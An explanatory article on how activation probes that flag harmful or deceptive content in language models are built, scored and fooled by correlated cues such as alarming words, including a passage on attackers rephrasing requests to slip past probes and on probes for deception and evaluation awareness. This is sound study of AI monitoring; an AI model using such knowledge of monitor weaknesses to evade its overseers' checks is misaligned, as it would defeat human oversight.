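# How reliable are probes that detect unsafe concepts inside AI models?

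## What a probe is and what would make it reliable

A probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside an AI model to score a concept, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime or whether an answer is deceptive. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest version in 2016 to study what neural networks compute at each stage. Probes have since become safety tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has deployed them in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

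A probe is useful as a warning only if its score tracks the concept it is named after. High accuracy on a test set doesn't show that it does, because a probe for harmful requests can score well by responding to alarming words.

### From a prompt to a score

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer converts each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from the current token and earlier ones, and a feedforward block then transforms each vector separately (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

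Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation or hidden state. Its individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Probes therefore use weighted combinations of coordinates, since there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for a concept such as harmfulness.

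XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words. One of the safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this set, and they classify prompts in a typical way.

Whoever builds a probe first has to choose a layer. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one that best separated safe from unsafe training prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, that was between layer 12 and layer 23, depending on which prompts were held out for testing. The best layer is often well before the last. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B for a probe that detects conversations where a mistake could do serious harm.

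Each token has its own activation, but the prompt needs a single score. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. Attention carries information forward, so these tokens can hold traces of everything before them. The method of combining tokens still matters, though. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods and found that using the last token alone did consistently badly, while a plain average came close to the best method, an average with learned weights. Taking the maximum over tokens makes the score depend on the single highest-scoring token, which suits some data but not others.

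This leaves one vector, x, of 4,096 numbers. The probe puts the numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant: score = w·x + b. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the prompt. Tsatsos used a threshold of zero, where the probe's estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. In a live product, a flag might block the reply or send the prompt to a slower, more expensive check.

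The probe just described is a linear probe, which means its score is a weighted sum of all the activation's coordinates plus a constant. One simple variety, the mean-difference probe, takes its weights from the difference between the average activations of the two classes. A subspace probe first projects the activation onto a few chosen directions and scores only that projection. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, built subspace probes for deception, choosing from the 100 directions along which their training activations varied most. They suspected that a probe that uses the full activation mixes general signs of deception with quirks of its training set, and that a well-chosen subspace might leave the quirks out.

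Both kinds are popular because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 4,096 multiplications per scored vector, while the model needs billions to process one token. The alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which Kramár and colleagues note could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models doing the same job, with similar accuracy.

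### Concepts as directions

A weighted sum can detect a concept only if the model represents that concept in a suitable form. Most probing assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation lies along the "harmful" direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry and "pyramid".

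The idea that networks represent concepts as directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", suggesting that a single direction represented gender. Researchers have since found evidence of directions for sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other concepts. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect these cases along with the failures, and criticize how loosely the field uses the hypothesis's name. The strong version, that every concept a network uses has its own direction, is false, but the weak version, that some concepts do, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover.

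The best-known exception is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions. On a single line, days from opposite sides of the circle would land on the same spot, so no single score can recover the day. The circle may itself be a simplification. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in small equal steps. The model's behaviour stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. They also checked tens of thousands of snippets of ordinary web text and found none with activations in the gaps between days. They argue that the model has seven separate states that happen to sit in a ring.

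Unlike weekdays, harmfulness and deception may each be represented by a single direction, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that a change to one layer's activation passes through non-linear steps in every later layer, so its eventual effect is not a simple sum. The fact that layers add their outputs together therefore doesn't show that concepts add up too, and the evidence for directions has to come from experiments. A direction that works in one context can also fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, at least when the conversation is about that information. A probe with fixed weights can't adjust to such a reversal.

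A probe's reliability also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the distinction was between "my" pieces and "yours". The model represented the pieces by whose turn it was rather than by colour. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is definite only if the model, the location inside it, the concept and the data are all specified. A claim that a probe works needs the same details.

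### Rankings and false alarms

Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives six prompts the following scores, invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a person? | yes | 2.1 |
| How do I make a bomb? | yes | 0.8 |
| How can I kill a Python process? | no | 0.5 |
| Write a friendly email that gets my colleague to reveal her password | yes | −0.4 |
| How do I bake bread? | no | −1.2 |
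| Give three tips for staying healthy | no | −2.0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in all of them except the pair of the password email and the Python question, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

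The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the probe flags at a given threshold. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags one of the three harmless prompts, the Python question, so the rate is one in three. It also flags two of the three harmful prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm, and the probe still flags the same two harmful prompts. Lowering it to −0.5 means the probe also flags the third harmful prompt, the password email, but the false alarm remains.

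AUROC can mislead because it ignores the threshold. If we subtract 1 from every score in the table, the ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But with the threshold left at zero, the probe now catches only one harmful prompt out of three. A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. The favoured probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.95 on their development datasets. But on their test data, with a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor they tried caught only 55%.

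### What "reliable" could mean

All of these numbers depend on the data used to train and test the probe. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Users may write longer prompts than the training set contains, spread a request over several turns, or disguise it deliberately. Developers can't train on every kind of input. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold for similar results, so they left such inputs out and looked for probe designs that would work on long inputs without that training.

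A probe can meet some requirements for reliability and fail others. The least demanding is that it correctly ranks new examples from the same source as its training set, which nearly every published probe does. A deployed probe must also rank examples correctly after a distribution shift, when the data differ from those it was trained on.

A probe should also be faithful, meaning that its score should follow the target concept and not correlated features, which are other properties that accompanied the concept in training. Good results on unfamiliar data are evidence of faithfulness but don't prove it, because the new data may contain the same correlation. For example, if every dataset of harmful requests is full of violent words, a probe that only detects those words will appear robust, but it may flag a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable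 for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on networks whose internal representations did not contain the target concept. The probes still reported the concept whenever a correlated feature was present, and they appeared more accurate as the correlation grew stronger.

Arguably, an alarm needs to be right but doesn't need to be faithful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) partly agrees, saying that a merely correlated signal can be acceptable if the correlation holds up on the data where people use the probe. That is hard to count on in safety work, because an attacker can get past a probe that detects certain words by using different ones.

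A much stronger claim is that the model uses what the probe detects. An activation can contain information that has no effect on what the model does next. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, and whether it uses that representation, which requires intervening on the model to test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, but pushing activations along the same direction barely changed the model's performance. A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, but saying that the probe reveals what the model "believes" or "intends" is justified only if the model does use it.

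A probe can be very accurate on prompts from the datasets it was trained on and still fail on prompts from a different dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the method of earlier papers, training classifiers on last-layer activations to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98% for every model they tried. They then tested probes trained on one collection of malicious questions on a different collection, HarmBench. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe detected 7.5% of the harmful prompts.

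A misplaced threshold could explain some of that, as in the table above, where subtracting 1 left the ranking unchanged. It can't easily explain all of it, because the same probe also flagged 5.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, an unfamiliar set of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe was hardly better at picking out harmful prompts than flagging prompts at random would be. The equivalent probe on the 70-billion-parameter version did worse, catching 0.5% of the harmful prompts and flagging 5.4% of the harmless ones.

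Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by having a language model rewrite malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A faithful probe would not have flagged the rewritten prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe trained with prompts from AdvBench, another malicious collection, still flagged about 79% of them. It had learned much of its classification from how people phrase such requests. Because a probe like this hasn't isolated a representation of harmfulness, researchers also can't use it to determine whether the model uses one.

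Some probes do better. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, and tested them on types of prompt that were not in the training data. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 across four models, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text of the prompt. The probes detected something that the text-only classifier missed, but much of their advantage disappeared on prompts from a different benchmark.

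## How a linear probe finds its direction and picks up correlated features

A linear probe's score, w·x + b, rises as the activation x moves in the direction of the weights w. The constant b doesn't affect how the probe ranks examples, so if two linear probes get different AUROCs on the same activations, the difference comes from the direction of w.

Researchers choose a linear probe's direction in four main ways. The resulting probes often perform about equally well on data like the training set, but their performance differs much more on other data, partly because they weight correlated features differently.

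### Four ways to choose the weights

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the w and b that make the training labels most probable. If y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, this means minimising the average of the loss log(1 + e^(−y × score)) over the training prompts. The loss is 1.31 for a harmful prompt that scores −1, 0.47 for one that scores 0.5, and 0.05 for one that scores 3. Examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore have most of the influence on w and b, though every example has a little.

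A support vector machine replaces that loss with max(0, 1 − y × score) and adds a penalty on the length of w. An example on the correct side with an absolute score of at least 1 adds nothing to the loss, so the result depends only on examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary. If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, the standard version finds the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

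The mean-difference probe needs no optimisation, because its weights are the average activation on harmful inputs minus the average on harmless ones, written δ. A coordinate gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between the classes, however much it varies within each class. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method, which they called "mass-mean probing", to separate true statements from false ones.

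Fisher's discriminant (1936) accounts for variation within each class. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much activations vary around their own class's mean and which coordinates vary together. A direction gets a large weight if the gap between the classes is large compared with the spread inside them. If the activations in each class vary equally in all directions, Fisher's direction points the same way as the mean difference.

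The mean difference and Fisher's direction are the two ends of a single family of directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this family as w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, δ is the mean difference, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. When λ is small, w is close to Fisher's direction, and as λ grows, the direction of w approaches that of the mean difference. Logistic regression is near the Fisher end. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly Fisher's direction.

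### From a direction to an AUROC

For any direction w, the average gap between the classes' scores is w·δ, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Fisher's direction is the one that maximises it. The ratio also determines the AUROC if the scores in each class are Gaussian and the classes are balanced. Pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference has mean w·δ. Its variance is 2wᵀΣw, because both prompts contribute. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

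AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. An SNR of 0 gives 0.5, an SNR of 2 gives 0.921, and a negative SNR gives less than 0.5, which means that the probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones.

The formula is a textbook result. It predicts a probe's AUROC on new data from the probe's fixed w and the new data's δ and Σ. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested the formula on language-model activations, using probes trained on other datasets, and the measured AUROCs lay mostly on the predicted curve.

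### A harm feature and a word cue

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates: a harm feature, which tracks whether the request is really harmful, and a word cue, which tracks alarming words. In the training data, harmful prompts average 2 higher than harmless ones on both coordinates, so δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the harm feature has a variance of 1 and the cue a variance of 0.25, and they vary independently. The cue's lower variance is plausible for real text, since a word is either present or not, while judging harm takes some interpretation.

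The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, (1, 1). Fisher's discriminant divides each gap by its variance, which gives (2/1, 2/0.25) = (2, 8), the same direction as (1, 4). Its SNR in training is (2 + 4×2)/√(1 + 16×0.25) = 10/√5 = 4.47, and its AUROC is Φ(3.16), or 0.999.

Suppose the probes stay fixed and the data changes in one of two ways, with the variances unchanged. In the first, harmless prompts contain alarming words as often as harmful ones do, so the cue becomes uninformative and δ = (2, 0). In the second, attackers word their requests politely while ordinary users ask how to kill a Python process, so the cue reverses and δ = (2, −2).

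| Direction (harm, cue) | AUROC in training | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher (1, 4) | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.03 |
| Fisher with λ = 1 (1, 1.6) | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.25 |
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 0.994 | 0.897 | 0.50 |
| Harm feature alone (1, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The order in the first column is reversed in the other two. Fisher's direction does best in training because it relies heavily on the cue, which supplies 8 points of the 10-point average gap between the classes. When the cue stops being informative, those 8 points disappear but the cue still varies. Its variance, multiplied by the square of its weight, 16, makes up four-fifths of the variance of the score. When the cue reverses, the 8 points push the score toward the wrong class, and the harm feature's 2 points are too few to offset them.

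Testing on held-out prompts from the same source wouldn't reveal any of this, because the results would match the first column. Anyone who picked the probe with the highest held-out AUROC would pick the one that fails worst. The probe that uses only the harm feature is the only faithful one of the four, but it would look like the weakest.

Moving λ from the Fisher end to the mean-difference end helps in this example, but it can't get past equal weights, because the average gap is the same for both coordinates. Preprocessing matters too. If we rescale both coordinates to the same overall variance before taking the mean difference, which is a common step, the weights come out as (1, 1.6), the same as in the λ = 1 row. (A probe confined to the direction of greatest variance would lean towards the harm feature instead.)

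In this example, the best fit in training is the worst under shift because Fisher's discriminant favours whatever is most consistent within each class, which here is the cue. When the concept is more consistent, the best fit in training can also be the best under shift. If the cue's variance were 4 instead of 0.25, Fisher's weights would be (4, 1), and its AUROC would be 0.943 in training and 0.897 with an uninformative cue, compared with 0.897 and 0.736 for the mean difference.

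### More coordinates than examples

The example assumes that we know the averages and variances exactly, but real probes often have fewer training examples than coordinates. For XSTest and Llama-3.1-8B, giving every prompt exactly the right score means solving 450 equations, one per prompt, with 4,096 unknown weights. Such a system normally has infinitely many solutions, even if we assign the labels by tossing a coin. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states that when there are far more coordinates than examples, some linear boundary separates the training data with high probability. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic-regression probes for 148 visual concepts on 100 images each, and every probe classified its training images perfectly.

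More data rules out solutions that work by coincidence, but several good ones may remain. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for gender in the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. They compared logistic regression with LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. The two methods found different subspaces, and a classifier could recover gender from either one as accurately as from the full activation. After they removed the subspace found by logistic regression, a classifier could still recover gender from what was left. BERT had stored the information redundantly, so neither subspace was its only representation of gender.

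When many directions fit the data perfectly, the data alone don't determine which one the probe learns. Logistic regression has no best solution in this case. Once w and b separate the classes, doubling them doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow forever. One remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that as a penalty on the squared weights shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the maximum-margin direction of a support vector machine. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that plain gradient descent reaches the same direction without a penalty, though very slowly.

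Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, behaves differently. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that it has two stages. At first, Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount per step, and the probe approaches the direction with the largest margin relative to its biggest single weight. It turns towards the ordinary maximum-margin direction only much later. The delay depends on how fast the steps shrink and on a tiny constant in the algorithm, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Under one common schedule for shrinking the steps, the delay grows exponentially as the constant gets smaller. Most people who train a probe with Adam probably stop long before the second stage. The direction they get depends on the coordinate axes, so a rotated copy of the model, of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe,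 could yield a different probe.

Fisher's discriminant also needs some positive λ when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because Σ then has no inverse. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights concentrate on directions in which the training examples of each class don't vary at all. The SNR on the training set becomes infinite in those directions, but only because the sample is too small to show any variation. The same λ can also have very different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Setting λ to 1 would give nearly the mean difference in the Llama model and almost no regularisation in the Gemma model.

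A maximum-margin probe can put some weight on a correlated feature even in the most favourable case, where the concept's own features already separate the classes perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this happens if the correlated feature predicts the right label for the examples nearest the boundary.

A small example shows why. Suppose harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (−1, −1), where the coordinates are again harm and cue. The harm feature alone separates them with a margin of 1, while equal weights on both features give a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). Adding a blatantly harmful prompt with no alarming words, at (3, −1), doesn't change this direction, because that prompt is also 1.41 from the boundary. Adding a borderline one at (1, −1) would push the weight on the cue to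 zero. Counterexamples in the training set affect this kind of probe only if they are difficult enough to fall inside the existing margin.

### Probes trained only on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe could detect a concept after learning only features correlated with it. They used ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and everyday objects such as horses, cars and buildings as the concepts. For horses, they first trained a logistic-regression probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50. Finally, they labelled those 50 false positives "horse" and trained a second probe to separate them from ordinary horse-free images, so none of the second probe's training images contained a horse.

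On real images with and without the concept, the false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Images that the researchers generated to activate the probes strongly suggest that both the ordinary car probe and the false-positive car probe had learned to respond to vegetation and stretches of road.

So a probe can come within seven points of normal accuracy without any example of its concept. It's less clear how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that a significant portion does, because the two probes for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ordinary probes for sink and toilet, which tend to appear in similar scenes, reached only 0.44. But the procedure accounts for some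 of this similarity. The first probe's false positives all score high on it, so a second probe that separates them from other images will tend to point the same way, whatever the first one had learned.

Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to how probes behave. Ying and colleagues used it to predict how well probes trained on one task would do on another, and it explained only about 6% of the variation in AUROC on a group of standard language benchmarks. A version that accounts for the covariance of the test data explained 94%. In the two-feature example, the mean difference and Fisher's direction have a cosine similarity of 0.86, yet when the cue becomes uninformative, one drops to 0.897 and the other to 0.736.

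In a second, more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object and replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely above guessing. Pasted backgrounds make an image look odd, which might explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

The main lesson also applies to language models, because the argument depends only on having activations, labels and a correlated feature. Researchers could collect a harmfulness probe's false positives and train a second probe on them. The closest experiment so far is Wang and colleagues' test with harmless rewrites of malicious prompts.

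The 74% and the 0.62 come from one image network, one collection of photographs and training sets of 100 images, so they don't apply to language-model probes, which researchers sometimes train on far more data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) used between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples per model. That is hundreds for every coordinate, so a perfect fit by coincidence isn't a concern, but a cue that runs through the whole dataset is a concern at any size. The background test also can't be applied directly to text. Researchers can cut a horse out of a photograph, but the harmfulness of a request isn't located in one part of the sentence, so they have to rewrite the text, and a rewrite may change more than they intended. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest training language-model probes to give the same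 score when the spelling, the capitalization or even the language changes.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The mean difference did better than Fisher's direction under shift in the two-feature example, and there is evidence that it is also more robust to noise. To see why, suppose that two classes differ only in the first coordinate and that the same large random disturbance affects both coordinates. The best way to detect the class is to cancel the disturbance by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so a well-trained classifier will have weights close to (1, −1), even though the second coordinate alone contains no information about the class. The mean difference is (1, 0), because a disturbance unrelated to the class averages out.

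Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a filter and the mean difference a pattern, a distinction borrowed from brain imaging. They tested both on image networks for which they could measure the true direction of a concept. For example, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and recorded how the activations changed. On three datasets and at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine. It also needed no tuning and stayed accurate when one coordinate was on a much larger scale than the rest.

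In the same experiments, the support vector machine was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier weights may be the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present, which is what a safety probe does.

These arguments only cover noise that is unrelated to the label, which is a larger limitation for safety. A correlated feature has different averages in the two classes, so it doesn't average out, and the word cue therefore keeps a full weight of 1 in the two-feature example. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if a cue is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception hardly moves the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that exception. Their ordinary probes became more accurate with more training data, but their mean-difference probes didn't. Replacing the backgrounds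 cut the accuracy of the mean-difference probes from 80% to 54%, so they were no more robust than the others on this test. Pahde and colleagues leave the problem of separating correlated concepts to future work.

For language models, the best evidence for the mean difference comes from steering, or adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats them like true ones. With directions from a set of statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker varied λ in three newer models and found that, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean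 difference than the best direction for detection was.

Steering results are weak evidence of how well a probe works as an alarm, and they don't prove that its direction is faithful. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text. These probes were unreliable at telling true from false, yet their mean-difference direction still scored 0.70 on the same steering test.

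Direct comparisons of detection on language models have given mixed results. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) trained probes on 400 examples each and tested them on held-out data. Fisher's discriminant beat the mean difference by 0.002 AUROC on the 54 easy cases and by 0.117 on the 22 hard ones. Logistic regression performed almost the same as Fisher's discriminant.

The mean difference sometimes works better than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), its AUROC was an average of 0.07 higher on text in the shorthand of clinical notes, the style furthest from the textbook prose of the training data. The two methods differed little on the other styles.

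Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on one set of trivia questions to detect whether a model's answers were correct, then tested them on two other question sets. With Gemma and Llama models, Fisher's discriminant beat the mean difference on both sets. With a Qwen model, the mean difference did better, with an AUROC of 0.67 on both sets against 0.64 and 0.60 for Fisher's discriminant, even though it had been close to chance on validation questions from the training source. The results on one of the two sets are hard to interpret because the models often asked for clarification, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer.

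Changing the training data can improve a probe more than changing the formula. In the two-feature example, if alarming words appeared equally often in harmful and harmless training prompts, δ would be (2, 0). Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference would then both give (1, 0), the harm feature alone, with an AUROC of 0.921 on all three kinds of data. Marks and Tegmark did something similar by training on statements about cities together with their negations. In the original statements, truth correlates with other properties, such as naming a city and a country that are closely associated. Adding "not" breaks that correlation, and their probes generalized better as a result. But balancing works only for cues that researchers think of and can vary. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the probes could still have been detecting what people commonly believe rather than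 what is true.

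## How a subspace probe is built and scored

A subspace probe's weights are restricted to certain directions to try to exclude cues that remain even in balanced training data. The probe can't use a word cue that lies entirely outside those directions, even if nobody knew the cue was there. It is hard to choose directions that keep the concept but exclude the cues.

### Projecting an activation

A subspace is a flat region that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. A basis is a minimal set of vectors whose weighted sums make up the whole subspace. For example, an activation might have three coordinates, x = (2, 1, 3), and the subspace might be the plane with the basis u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, which makes the arithmetic easy.

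The dot products u₁·x = 2 and u₂·x = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 are the coordinates of x within the plane. Multiplying each basis vector by its coordinate and adding the results gives (2, 1.8, 2.4), the point on the plane closest to x. The remainder, (0, −0.8, 0.6), is perpendicular to the plane.

The columns of the matrix U are the basis vectors, and Uᵀx gives the coordinates. If P = UUᵀ, then Px is the projected point. Here the rows of P are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.48, 0.64). Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. A different basis of perpendicular unit vectors for the same plane would give different coordinates but the same P. Researchers erase a subspace by keeping only the remainder, (I − P)x.

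The methods for finding a subspace often produce directions that aren't perpendicular. In that case, Naowarat and colleagues put the directions side by side in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation that gives a perpendicular basis for the same subspace. SVD also ranks the new directions by how much of the original matrix each one accounts for.

### Finding the subspace

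The simplest approach is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on the training activations and keep the directions along which they vary most, as Yoo and Skapars did for deception. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the components it finds may not capture the concept. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an example in which the first component is nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction, because the activations vary more for other reasons. With prompts, those reasons could include topic, length and language.

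Comparing matched pairs cancels much of this unrelated variation. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), which puts each text into a prompt about how much of some concept the text contains and records the activation at the last token. It then subtracts the activations of paired texts and runs PCA on the differences. The first component becomes the "reading vector", and a new text's score is the dot product of its activation with that vector. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LAT averaged up to 60.7% accuracy across three LLaMA-2 chat models, while the better of two baselines averaged 47.2%.

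The order of subtraction matters because PCA normally begins by removing the average, and we want to find the average difference between harmful and harmless. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept, and two pairs give the harmful-minus-harmless differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Removing their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component lies along the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. If we reverse the subtraction for the second pair, the differences are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Removing their average, (0, 1), leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the first principal component lies along the concept.

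*Representation Engineering* alternates the order within pairs when it looks for processes such as lying, and *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reversing half of its 4,000 pairs. One version in *EasySteer* (2025) achieves the same effect by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. Without reversal, PCA would have no variance to use if every difference were identical, even though the plain average of the differences would be exactly right.

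A principal component also has an arbitrary sign, since v and −v describe the same line, so researchers need labelled examples to decide which direction means "harmful". Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, used LAT to predict whether programs were correct, and chose the sign that tended to give working programs higher scores.

Building the subspace from class averages uses the labels from the start. With two classes, the subspace has one dimension, the direction of the difference between the two averages. With 28 classes, such as professions, the differences between the averages span up to 27 dimensions.

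Another method is to train several linear probes and stack their weights. A linear probe's output depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weights, so the outputs of several probes depend only on the subspace their weights span. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call what remains after discarding every other direction the "probe-visible quotient". The probes can target different subconcepts, or the same concept in successive rounds. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), researchers train a classifier, remove its direction from the data, train another on what is left, and repeat. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

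*Null It Out* concludes that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the single direction between the class averages protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) proves that, for any convex loss, including logistic regression's, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average. Removing one direction can equalise two averages, which explains the 2022 result. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

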